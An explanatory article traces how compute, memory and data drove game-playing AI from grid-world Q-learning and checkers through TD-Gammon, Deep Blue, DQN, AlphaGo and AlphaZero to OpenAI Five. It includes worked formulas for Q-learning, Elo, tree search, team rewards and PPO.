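# Computing power and progress in game-playing AI, from grid worlds to Dota 2

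## What do computing power, memory and data do for a game-playing program?

Game-playing AI is research that builds programs to play games, at first mostly board games and later video games too. Games make convenient tests because the rules are explicit, the result is clear, and a computer can play the same game millions of times. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) lists backgammon in 1992, chess in 1997, Atari video games in 2013 and Go in 2016 as landmarks. OpenAI Five, the program the paper describes, beat the world champions in April 2019 at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight in real time to destroy each other's base.

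Over the same decades, researchers used more and more compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs for a task, on such programs. This growth led to the simple claim that more compute took AI from toy games to Dota 2 and that adding still more will take it further. Berner and colleagues hold a version of this claim. They relied on existing learning methods, credit the result to scale, and hypothesise that the same methods can solve any contest between two opposed teams that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2020), likened large computers to telescopes because bigger ones let researchers look further ahead at what home computers will one day be able to train. More recently, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) put a version of the claim into formulas. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning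 Scaling Laws*, they predicted the results of training runs in two games, Starpilot and Craftax, across a hundredfold increase in compute, and they set a new best result in Craftax by using more compute.

OpenAI, the company behind OpenAI Five, named algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI progress in its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*. It wrote that in many domains at the time, more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but that massive compute sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of the algorithms. Sebastian Risi of the IT University of Copenhagen, quoted in Science News' *AI can learn real-world skills from playing StarCraft and Minecraft*, says the ultimate idea is to use game-playing algorithms on real-world challenges.

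### A game small enough for a table

A grid world is a toy environment made of square cells. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) defines it as having a single agent that steps left, right, up or down. In a 10 × 10 grid with a goal in one corner, for example, the agent is the program that picks the steps, and the environment is everything else: the squares, the walls at the edge and the goal. After each step, the environment returns the agent's new position and a reward, which is a single number. *Smooth Q-learning* (2021), which uses a larger grid, gives 100 points for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step, so longer routes earn a lower total reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing a step based on its position. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The software that runs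 the grid is a simulator, and the agent can practise in many copies of it at once.

The simplest learner keeps a table with one entry for every pair of square and step, which on this grid makes 100 × 4 = 400 numbers. Each entry estimates the reward that will follow if the agent takes that step from that square and plays as well as it can afterwards. All 400 start at zero. After every step the program corrects one of them by the Q-learning rule:

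new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value at the next square − old value)

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ, a number below one, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. *Smooth Q-learning* sets α to 0.1 and γ to 0.9. At first the agent wanders until it reaches the goal by chance. The game ends there, so no future reward is added, and the entry for that last step rises from 0 to 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the agent reaches the neighbouring square in a later game by a step whose entry is still 0, that entry rises to 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 10) = 0.8. The value of the goal spreads backwards in this way, one square at a time. With enough games, the entries along the best route settle at 100 for the last step, 89 for the one before it (−1 + 0.9 × 100), 79.1 for the one before that, and about 8 in the opposite corner, eighteen steps from the goal. The agent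 can then take the step with the highest entry in each square. During training it must also sometimes step at random, or it may keep repeating the first route that worked.

If we add a second agent to the grid to hunt the first, the hunter becomes part of the first agent's environment, and someone has to supply it. In self-play, the program uses copies or earlier versions of the policy in training as opponents, so the opponents improve along with the agent and no human has to play.

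The hunter also enlarges the table from 400 entries to 40,000, because both positions now matter and there are 100 × 100 combinations of them. With a third agent, the table needs 4 million entries, and with ten pieces on the board it would need 4 × 10^20. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) discusses this growth, known as the curse of dimensionality, as part of its argument that tables are not enough.

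### Why Dota 2 needs a neural network

A table requires a lot of experience as well as storage. Each update corrects a single entry, so the agent must visit every situation, usually many times, before the table is useful there. An experiment in *Quantum enhancements for deep reinforcement learning in large spaces* (2019) shows that this is a problem even for small tables. On an empty grid of 100 × 100 squares, a table with four steps per square has only 40,000 entries, which any computer can hold. Yet the agents that used tables did little better than random wandering, while agents with a small neural network came close to the best possible play. The test favors the network, because without obstacles the best policy is nearly the same everywhere (go up or right), so treating squares alike helps a great deal. *Smooth Q-learning* got some of the same benefit without a network by letting each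 correction also adjust the values for similar squares and steps, and the values in its table settled significantly faster.

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It turns a description of the situation into an output, such as a value for each move or a probability of choosing it. The network typically has far fewer weights than there are situations, and changing one weight changes the output for many situations. Experience in one position therefore affects play in positions the agent has never met. This effect, called generalisation, can improve play, but a correction that helps in one position may make play worse in another. For many combinations of network and learning rule, nobody can guarantee that the values will settle.

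Dota 2 has too many possible states to list in a table. At every step OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers describing the game. If each could take only two values, there would be 2^16,000 (roughly 10^4,816) possible descriptions. Most of those could never arise in play, but the rest would still be too many for any table to hold. Berner and colleagues instead used a network of about 159 million parameters.

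### Compute before the game and during it

Training compute is the computation that goes into producing an agent before anyone uses it. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. For large training runs, they often use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

OpenAI estimated the computation used to train DQN, the 2013 program that learned Atari games with a neural network in place of the Q-learning table. One pass through the network takes about 2.5 million multiply-and-add pairs, each counted as two operations, and calculating the corrections to the network as well triples the number of operations. With 32 situations in each update and 5 million updates, the total is roughly 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP, or 0.00003 petaflop/s-days. Berner and colleagues report 770 petaflop/s-days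 for OpenAI Five, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is nearly 30 million times as much.

Where a paper gives too little detail for such a count, OpenAI multiplies the number of processors by their rated speed, the days of training and an assumed rate of use, usually a third for graphics processors (GPUs). For AlexNet, an image-recognition network, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. In general, OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three for results after 2012, and within a factor of ten for older ones. The convention also leaves out some of the computing. OpenAI Five's figure covers only the adjustment of the network, which was roughly 30% of the cost in dollars. It excludes choosing moves in the practice games and running those games, which each cost about the same amount.

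Playing-time compute is the computing power an agent uses to choose its moves in an actual game. AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program, used a lot of it because it searched through many possible continuations before each move, a technique known as Monte Carlo tree search. Its largest version ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 ordinary processors. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* points out that no earlier Go program on record had used nearly as much, and therefore questions how much of AlphaGo's advance came from better methods.

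*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports that a program playing Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, used about 4.12 million FLOP for each position it examined. Choosing a move after examining 64 positions, the number used in training, therefore took about 2.6 × 10^8 FLOP. The games come from Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, which found that training compute and playing-time compute can substitute for each other. This surprised Jones at first, because search during play takes much less compute. Jones's eventual explanation was that search has to find a good move only for the position on the board, whereas training has to prepare for all the positions that might come up.

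OpenAI Five did not search ahead during play, as AlphaGo did. Thinking Complete's *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018) stresses that whatever OpenAI Five needed for long plans was already in its network. Comparing the two systems by training compute alone therefore leaves out much of what made AlphaGo strong.

### Memory and data

At four bytes a number, a table of 400 numbers takes 1,600 bytes, and OpenAI Five's parameters take only about 0.6 gigabytes. The records these programs learn from, which hold the agent's observations, actions and rewards, take more space. For a single Dota 2 game of 20,000 steps, at 16,000 numbers a step, one player's observations alone would take about 1.3 gigabytes uncompressed.

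Hidden information requires a different kind of memory. A Dota 2 team sees only the area near its own units and buildings, and the same view can occur in very different situations, so the agent has to remember what it observed earlier in the game. OpenAI Five did this with an LSTM, a type of network that passes an internal state from one step to the next.

Data can come from people or from a simulator. AlphaGo learned partly by imitating human games and partly by self-play. OpenAI Five used no human games, and according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), it played about 180 years' worth of Dota 2 against itself every day. In a simulated game, compute produces the data, so a laboratory that doubles the machines running the game also doubles the agent's experience. Compute and data have mostly grown together, which makes it harder to credit progress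 to compute alone. The need for a simulator also explains the condition that Berner and colleagues attach to their hypothesis, because extra processors do not bring extra experience when nobody can simulate the task in bulk.

### Measuring skill and difficulty

To relate any of these inputs to skill, researchers need a scale of skill, and for games between opponents the common one is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

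expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. For a lead of 200 points this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1 / 1.316, or about 0.76; for a lead of 400 it gives about 0.91. Only differences carry meaning, and only among players rated in the same pool, so a Hex program's 2,000 and a chess player's 2,000 have nothing to do with each other. Elo also seems to suit forecasting: Zheng and colleagues found it much more predictable than the average raw score.

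Difficulty has no such single scale, but the grid world suggests what makes a game harder to learn. In a long game, the reward that matters may arrive thousands of steps after the decision that earned it, and its value has to spread back through all of those steps. More possible actions mean more to try in each situation, and a larger observation means more situations to tell apart. With more players, there are more policies to anticipate and, in a team game, to coordinate.

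Berner and colleagues compare chess, Go and Dota 2 on most of these counts. Their figure of 20,000 steps for Dota 2 comes from a game of about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second, with an action on every fourth frame. Multiplying the choices at each step gives about 10^123 possible lines of play in chess, 10^360 in Go and more than 10^78,000 in Dota 2. These figures overstate the gap because, as OpenAI noted in its 2018 post on OpenAI Five, most single actions in Dota 2 have little effect, whereas almost every move in chess or Go is strategic. The post also gives 40 moves for a chess game where the later paper gives 80, probably because chess players count a move by each side as one.

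| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a game | about 80 moves | about 150 moves | about 20,000 steps |
| Choices at each turn or step | about 35 | about 250 | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the character played |
| Numbers in one observation | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 16,000 |
| Hidden information | none | none | the map beyond the team's own view |
| Players | two | two | ten, in two teams of five |
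| Pace | in turns | in turns | real time |

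## How did programs get from block worlds and backgammon to Go?

### Hand-written rules, and a program that adjusted its own

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote SHRDLU, a program that controlled a simulated robot arm in a blocks world, a table of coloured blocks and pyramids. A user could type an instruction in ordinary English, for example to put a pyramid on a green cube, and SHRDLU worked out which objects the sentence meant, moved any obstacles and made the move. It could also answer questions about what it had done and why. It ran on a PDP-10, a Digital Equipment Corporation mainframe.

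Nearly everything SHRDLU could do came from rules that Winograd had written. This worked for a few shapes on a table, but every new kind of object needed new rules. A faster computer would have answered sooner, but someone would still have had to write those rules.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had been working on a way around this since the early 1950s with a program for checkers. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached by adding up features of the board, such as the difference in pieces, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel chose the features, and the program adjusted the weights to bring its score for the current position closer to the score it got by looking further ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* traces temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes the Q-learning rule, back to a checkers program. Samuel's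 program also practised against a copy of itself, an early form of self-play.

By 1959 Samuel was using an IBM 704, which could do about 12,000 floating-point additions a second. In one experiment the program stored positions it had analysed for reuse. The store grew to about 53,000 positions on magnetic tape, just under a megabyte, while checkers has roughly 5 × 10^20 positions. It helped in openings and endings, where the same positions recur, but did little for the middle of the game. The adjusted weights were more useful there because they also applied to positions the program had not analysed before. Samuel reported that the program learned to play better than he did in eight to ten hours of machine play. In 1962 a later version won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player, who won the rematch a year later.

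### Backgammon, where self-play worked early

Samuel's program could only weigh the features he had thought of. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned entirely by self-play. The network took in the board and estimated each side's chance of winning. If it gave a player a 60% chance before a move and 50% after the opponent's reply, the learning rule lowered the earlier estimate a little. At the end of the game, the rule used the actual result in place of the later estimate.

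TD-Gammon's network had a single layer between input and output. In the version that practised for 1.5 million games, this layer had 80 units and the whole network had about 16,000 weights, few enough to train on one IBM workstation. This version lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes TD-Gammon's level as superhuman, which somewhat overstates that result, though later versions did better.

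TD-Gammon used most of its compute in training. During a game, it could choose a move by rating only the positions its legal moves led to. Looking further ahead in backgammon takes much more compute, because two dice have 21 distinct rolls and each roll allows about 20 plays, so every additional turn multiplies the number of positions by about 400.

Early attempts to repeat backgammon's success in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Mnih and colleagues recount that many researchers concluded backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice push the program into new positions and make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. Other researchers showed that Q-learning with a neural network could produce ever more extreme estimates. Most of the field went back to simple weighted sums, which had better guarantees against this problem. More computing power might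 not have changed that decision.

### Why looking one move further multiplies the work

Chess programs, by contrast, used their compute during the game. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) recount in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that Alan Turing, with no computer able to run his chess algorithm, worked through it by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes a move to look two moves ahead. By 1957 Alex Bernstein had a program that could play a whole game on an IBM 704, the same model Samuel used.

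Such a program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move best for itself. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so each further turn multiplies the number of final positions by 35. There are about 1.8 billion after six turns and about 2.3 trillion after eight. A computer that examines 200 million positions a second would need about 9 seconds for six turns, more than five minutes for seven and about three hours for eight.

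Alpha-beta pruning reduces this work. If the program has found a safe move and then finds that another move loses the queen to one reply, it can skip the other replies to that move. In the best case, when the program always examines the strongest moves first, pruning cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root, so a search of twelve turns takes about as much work as a full search of six. Each additional turn still multiplies the work by about six.

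Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, evaluated 200 million positions a second with 480 specialised processors. It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4 points to 2 in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Training compute contributed little to its play, because strong players and programmers designed the features it used to score positions and tuned their weights. Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe chess programs of this type in general the same way in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

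### What ten times the computing power was worth

If every turn of look-ahead multiplies the work, steady improvement should need exponentially growing compute. Thompson and colleagues tested this on the historical record. They collected the strength and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, over which time the power in use grew by a factor of about 10^8. By computing power they mean what a program used to play, so this is playing-time compute. The line that fits best has the form

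Elo = constant + 242 × log10(computing power)

so ten times the computing power goes with 242 more Elo points, or an expected score of about 0.80 against the weaker program. A doubling is worth about 73 points, and a gain of 1,000 points takes nearly 14,000 times the power. For 104 results in Go, the corresponding figure was 246 points.

The lines for chess and Go have similar slopes, but the chess line fits better. Differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in strength among the chess programs, but only 49% among the Go programs. A typical Go program was about 400 points above or below the line, as large a difference as a fortyfold change in computing power would make.

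Software also improved as computers became faster, so it may account for some of the 242 points. Thompson and colleagues base their view that computing power caused the gains on engineering experiments, not on the statistics. For chess, some support comes from the Deep Blue team, which estimated while planning its hardware that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 points. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer with a 100 MHz processor. The remaining 12% of the variation in chess is therefore a poor measure of what better methods contributed.

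On the chess line, ten times the computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about four. Whether that is a poor return depends on the scale used. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a straight line between Elo and the logarithm of compute is equivalent to a power law between compute and the odds of winning. It also notes that chess programs beyond a certain level can beat any human, and further Elo gains don't change that.

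### Learning Atari games from the screen

Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, a London AI company, returned to the combination that had worked for TD-Gammon. Their program, DQN, learned seven games for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, from the picture on the screen and the changes in the score. They used the same network design and the same learning settings for all seven, with one small exception, and trained a new network for each game. The program repeats the following steps:

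1. It turns the 210 × 160 colour picture grey, shrinks it and crops it to the 84 × 84 pixels that show the playing area.
2. It stacks the four latest pictures, because one picture alone does not show which way a ball is moving.
3. The network turns the stack into a value estimate for every available action, of which there are between 4 and 18.
4. The program takes the action with the highest estimate, or sometimes a random one. At first all its actions are random, and over the first million frames the share falls to one in ten. It normally repeats the chosen action for four frames, which saves computing. In Space Invaders this made the lasers invisible, because they blink, so the researchers used three.
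5. It stores the pictures, the action, the reward and the pictures that followed in a replay memory, which keeps the latest million frames.
6. It draws 32 stored experiences at random and applies the Q-learning rule from the grid world to them, changing the network's weights instead of entries in a table.

The replay memory is the main addition to Q-learning. Without it, the network would learn from a run of nearly identical frames and keep adapting to whatever the agent was doing at the time. If the agent's best action were to move left, for example, almost all its new experience would come from the left of the screen. Drawing at random from a million stored frames mixes old behaviour with new and lets the network learn from the same experience several times. Mnih and colleagues saw none of their networks diverge, although they had no proof that this could not happen.

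At one byte per pixel, a frame takes 84 × 84 = 7,056 bytes, and a million frames take about 7 gigabytes. A program that stored all four frames before and all four after each action would need 56 gigabytes, so it is better to store each frame once and assemble the stacks when needed. The network has about 680,000 weights, or 2.7 megabytes at four bytes each. One of the graphics cards used for AlexNet a year earlier had 3 gigabytes of memory, enough for the network but less than half of what the frames needed. *Deep In-GPU Experience Replay* (2018) notes that open-source versions keep the experiences in the computer's main memory and must copy each one to the graphics card whenever they use it.

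How the program uses its memory also matters. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) changed DQN to replay experiences more often when it had more to learn from them. This version did better in 41 of 49 games than the one that chose experiences uniformly at random.

After ten million frames, DQN scored higher than an expert human player in Breakout (168 to 31), Enduro (470 to 368) and Pong (20 to −3). It reached a little over half of the expert's score in Beam Rider and far less in the other three games, with 1,705 points against 28,010 in Seaquest. Mnih and colleagues wrote that those three games were harder because they require strategies that extend over long periods. The human scores are medians after about two hours of play, so the expert learned much faster than DQN.

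OpenAI estimates that the DQN training run took about 2.7 × 10^-5 petaflop/s-days, but this is about a sixth too low because it assumes three stacked frames where the paper uses four. At the utilization OpenAI assumes, one of the graphics cards used for AlexNet could do this much arithmetic in less than an hour and a half. Yet at the speed given in the paper, 50,000 updates in about half an hour, the 5 million updates in OpenAI's calculation would take about 50 hours. The arithmetic speed of 2013 chips therefore probably didn't limit DQN, whose stable learning came from its replay memory.

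### AlphaGo and the problem of judging a position

Go was hard for the chess approach because a position has about 250 legal moves and nobody could write a good rule for scoring one. *Learning to Play* (2026) says the game is so subtle that programs had to learn how to score positions. From 2006, programs using Monte Carlo tree search worked without such a rule by playing a position out to the end many times with quick, rough moves and counting how often each side won. These programs reached a strong amateur level.

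AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, added neural networks to this search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training them in three stages, each on 50 GPUs. First, a policy network trained for about three weeks to predict the moves of strong amateurs from about 28 million positions, reaching 57% accuracy. A copy of this network then played about 1.3 million games against its own earlier versions in one day, after which it beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, a value network trained for one week to predict the winner from a position.

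The collection's 160,000 human games were too few to train the value network well. It memorised their results, with an average error of 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers had AlphaGo's policy network play more than 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each. This brought the average error to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

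During a game, AlphaGo combines the networks in a search that consists of many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows, at every turn, the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × P × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move and c is a constant. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, AlphaGo evaluates it with the value network and a quick playout, and adds the result to the averages of all the moves that led there. After thousands of simulations it plays the move with the most visits.

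This formula can correct the policy network. For example, suppose c = 1 and the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1. The first simulations mostly try A, but some find a strong reply to it. After 100 simulations, A might have 80 visits and an average result of 0.40, and B 20 visits and an average of 0.55. The formula gives 0.40 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.47 for A and 0.55 + 0.1 × 10/21 = 0.60 for B, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps its average, it will overtake A in visits and AlphaGo will play it, although the network alone would have chosen A.

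Search made AlphaGo much stronger. Its Elo rating was 1,517 with the policy network alone, 2,890 with search on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and 3,140 with search spread over 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The networks were the same, so the gains came from compute used during play. In October 2015, the larger system beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first win by a program over a professional on a full board without a handicap. It won their five faster, informal games by only 3–2.

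A later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that it used 7,500 times as much computing power in play as Deep Blue had. Yet according to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. AlphaGo used the additional power to judge each position better.

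### Learning without human games

AlphaGo used search to choose moves but learned most of its policy from people. AlphaGo Zero (2017) also used search to learn. It began with random weights and only the rules of Go. In every position of its practice games, it ran 1,600 simulations and chose a move based on how often the search had visited each option. It then adjusted a single network to bring the network's move probabilities closer to each move's share of the visits, and its estimate of the position closer to the game's result.

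In the example with moves A and B, the search might end with 70% of its visits on B. The correction raises the network's probability for B and lowers it for A, so the next search in a similar position starts from a better guess and can look further ahead along the important lines. The games improve along with the network, and the cycle continues as long as searching finds better moves than the network does alone.

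This makes search part of the training compute. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. At about 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, that is more than a trillion network evaluations, while the corrections to the network used only about 1.4 billion positions. Almost all of the computing went into choosing moves for practice games. OpenAI estimated that training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That implies about 1,700 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, some 60 million times OpenAI's figure for DQN.

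| | AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from | human games and self-play | human games and self-play | 4.9 million games of self-play | 29 million games of self-play |
| Hardware in play | 176 GPUs and 1,202 CPUs | 48 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |
| Elo in the final tournament | 3,144 | 3,739 | not included | 5,185 |
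| Main match | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 100–0 against the Lee Sedol version | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 without any search, which made it almost as strong as the program that had beaten Fan Hui using 176 GPUs. Training now provided most of the strength that had previously come from search during the game, though search still added more than 2,100 points to the new network's rating.

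DeepMind (2017) explained the improvement by saying that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The 100–0 result is weak evidence for this, because the network had changed too. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. In a fairer comparison, they trained the new network to predict human moves. This player was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player became stronger within 24 hours.

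AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero's opponent in the 89–11 match, used the same learning method and network design but started from human games and used some hand-designed features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games clearly did not prevent superhuman play. Its rating of 4,858 was 327 points below AlphaGo Zero's. Dropping human games was probably less important for playing strength than for making the method usable in games without a large archive of expert play.

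### The same program for chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero applied one method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training separately for each game with the same network design and almost the same settings. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the practice games and only 16 newer ones to adjust the network. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. It was this fast because so many chips ran at once. A single first-generation TPU would have needed about five years to play the practice games for chess and 178 years for Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), a preliminary version of the study, reports 44 million practice games for chess and 24 million for shogi.

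AlphaZero played on one machine with 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores. Its chess opponent was Stockfish, a leading traditional program. In the preliminary study, the programs had a fixed one minute per move, and Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest. The final study used more usual conditions, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. This is a lead of only about 50 Elo points, although frequent draws compress the scale at this level. AlphaZero also won 91% of its games against Elmo, the champion shogi program, and 61% against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

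AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Each AlphaZero evaluation required a pass through a deep network, and the two programs ran on different kinds of chip, so examining fewer positions did not necessarily mean using less computation. But AlphaZero gained more from additional thinking time in the preliminary study, and in the final one it still beat Stockfish when given a tenth as much time. Until then, many researchers had believed that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess.

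AlphaZero used no human games, opening books or hand-written scoring rules, but it still needed the exact rules of each game. Every simulation starts from a board that both players can see in full and uses those rules to work out which position follows from a move.

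## How did OpenAI Five learn Dota 2, and what did its computing buy?

AlphaZero's search method would be hard to use in Dota 2. Part of the map is hidden, so a search has no definite position to start from. The rules also fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code. OpenAI pointed out in 2018 that this code takes milliseconds to advance the game by one frame, whereas a chess or Go engine needs nanoseconds. OpenAI Five therefore played without search, and its strength had to come from training.

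### From the game to an action

The two teams have their bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team loses when the enemy destroys the main building in its base, the ancient. Towers defend the three paths, called lanes, that connect the bases. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Each side also has a steady supply of weak units, called creeps, which walk towards the enemy base on their own and attack whatever they meet. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and grow stronger by buying items and improving their abilities. A team must keep choosing between collecting resources, fighting and attacking buildings, and an early advantage may not help it win until half an hour later.

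OpenAI Five received the state of the game as numbers, 7.5 times a second. Berner and colleagues count 1,200 categorical values, such as a unit's type, and 14,534 other values for each hero, or roughly 16,000 in total. Most of them describe the position, speed and health over the last 16 steps of up to 189 heroes, creeps, buildings and other units. When an enemy hero disappears from view, the network keeps receiving the hero's last visible data and the time since it was last seen.

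The first layers of the network condense all this into one list of numbers for the LSTM, whose 4,096 units each store one value. At every step, the LSTM uses the new observation and its previous output to calculate how much of each stored value to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. Training sets the parameters for these calculations, so the network can learn which facts are worth remembering, such as which lane an enemy was heading for before it vanished. The LSTM contains 84% of the network's 159 million parameters.

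The output is a type of action, such as moving, attacking or using a particular item, plus the details it needs: a target among the 189 units, a point on a 9 × 9 grid, and a delay of up to three frames. The June 2018 version of OpenAI Five reacted in 80 milliseconds. The later version took 217 milliseconds on average, a little faster than the 250 milliseconds people typically take to respond to something they see.

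Each hero had its own copy of the network. The five copies had the same parameters, but each had a separate internal state and an input that identified its hero. They received nearly the same observations because teammates in Dota 2 share their view of the map. They could not send each other messages. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan had expected teamwork to require some communication, but he then noted that every copy received its teammates' positions, health and abilities, and could infer their recent actions from changes in this information. In the final version, the copies also pooled part of their processed observations before these reached the LSTM.

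OpenAI Five needed little computing power during a match. One step of its LSTM took about 270 million operations, so five heroes needed about 10 billion operations a second, roughly a thousandth of the rated speed of one GPU used to train it.

### What counted as good play

It is hard to tell which steps helped from a single reward at the end of a 20,000-step game, so the researchers added rewards for results that experienced players value. Winning earned every hero on the team 5 points, and destroying an outermost tower earned each of them 2.25. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold, so 500 gold were worth 3 points. The researchers subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, because whatever helps one team hurts the other. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because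 heroes collect far more reward late in the game and training would otherwise have concentrated on the final stages.

They still had to decide how far teammates should share their rewards. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero received

(1 − τ) × ρ + τ × ρ̄

where τ is a setting the researchers named team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates nothing, so the average is 2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 points and the others 0.6 each. With τ = 1, all five receive 2. Low values worked better at the start of training, when heroes still had to learn to fight and had clearer feedback on their own actions. OpenAI Five began at 0.3 and ended at 1.

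The additional rewards sped up learning, but an agent could learn without them. Berner and colleagues measured progress with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a random player scores 0 and a player who is about 8.3 points ahead of an opponent wins 80% of their games. Their hand-written program, which could beat beginners, was rated about 105. A small training run that based rewards only on winning or losing reached 155, although it took far more experience than the same run with all the rewards. In the one-on-one version of the game, training this way was about ten times slower and ended at a lower skill level.

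Training on these rewards could also miss improvements. While investigating a failed change, a team member found that setting 128 of the agent's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this because zeroing the parameters barely changed the total reward. They do not know why zero worked so well.

### How PPO changes the network

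OpenAI Five learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an existing method. The researchers had considered others, including Q-learning, but PPO was the first to show progress. The network gives a probability for each available action and also estimates the reward still to come. After some play, the program subtracts this estimate from the rewards that followed an action to get the advantage, A. PPO makes the action more likely if A is positive, meaning that it turned out better than expected, and less likely if A is negative.

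Since A depends partly on luck, and on how the agent played when it gathered the data, PPO limits each change. Let r be the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO adjusts the parameters to increase the average of

min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

where clip(r) is r itself between 0.8 and 1.2 and the nearer of those two limits otherwise. For example, suppose a hero had a probability of 0.10 of retreating, did retreat, and did better than expected, with A = 2. Raising the probability to 0.12 makes r = 1.2 and the expression 2.4. Raising it to 0.15 makes r = 1.5, but the expression stays at 2.4, so PPO has no reason to go that far on this evidence.

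The latest version played 80% of its practice games against itself. It played the other 20% against earlier versions, so that it would not lose the ability to beat older strategies. Each time it beat an old version, that version became less likely to appear again. The researchers also varied the heroes' starting strength, their items and other conditions. They had learned to do this in 2017, when an early one-on-one agent beat scripted programs but played poorly against people until its practice games were randomised.

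### Half a minute of play, from the game server and back

Each of these practice games runs on an ordinary processor at about half its normal speed, because slightly more than twice as many games can then run at once. The processor sends each hero's observation to a GPU, which handles about 60 observations together and returns an action for each. After 256 steps, or 34 seconds of game time, the processor sends the record of play to one of the optimisers, the GPUs that adjust the network.

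The optimiser stores the record as 16 pieces of 16 steps each, in a buffer that holds 4,096 pieces. For each update, it draws 120 pieces at random and calculates how PPO would change each parameter. All the optimisers average their results and make the same change. After 32 updates they publish a new version of the parameters, and the GPUs that choose the moves soon fetch it. The game with the attacked tower then continues under a slightly different policy, a minute or two after the attack.

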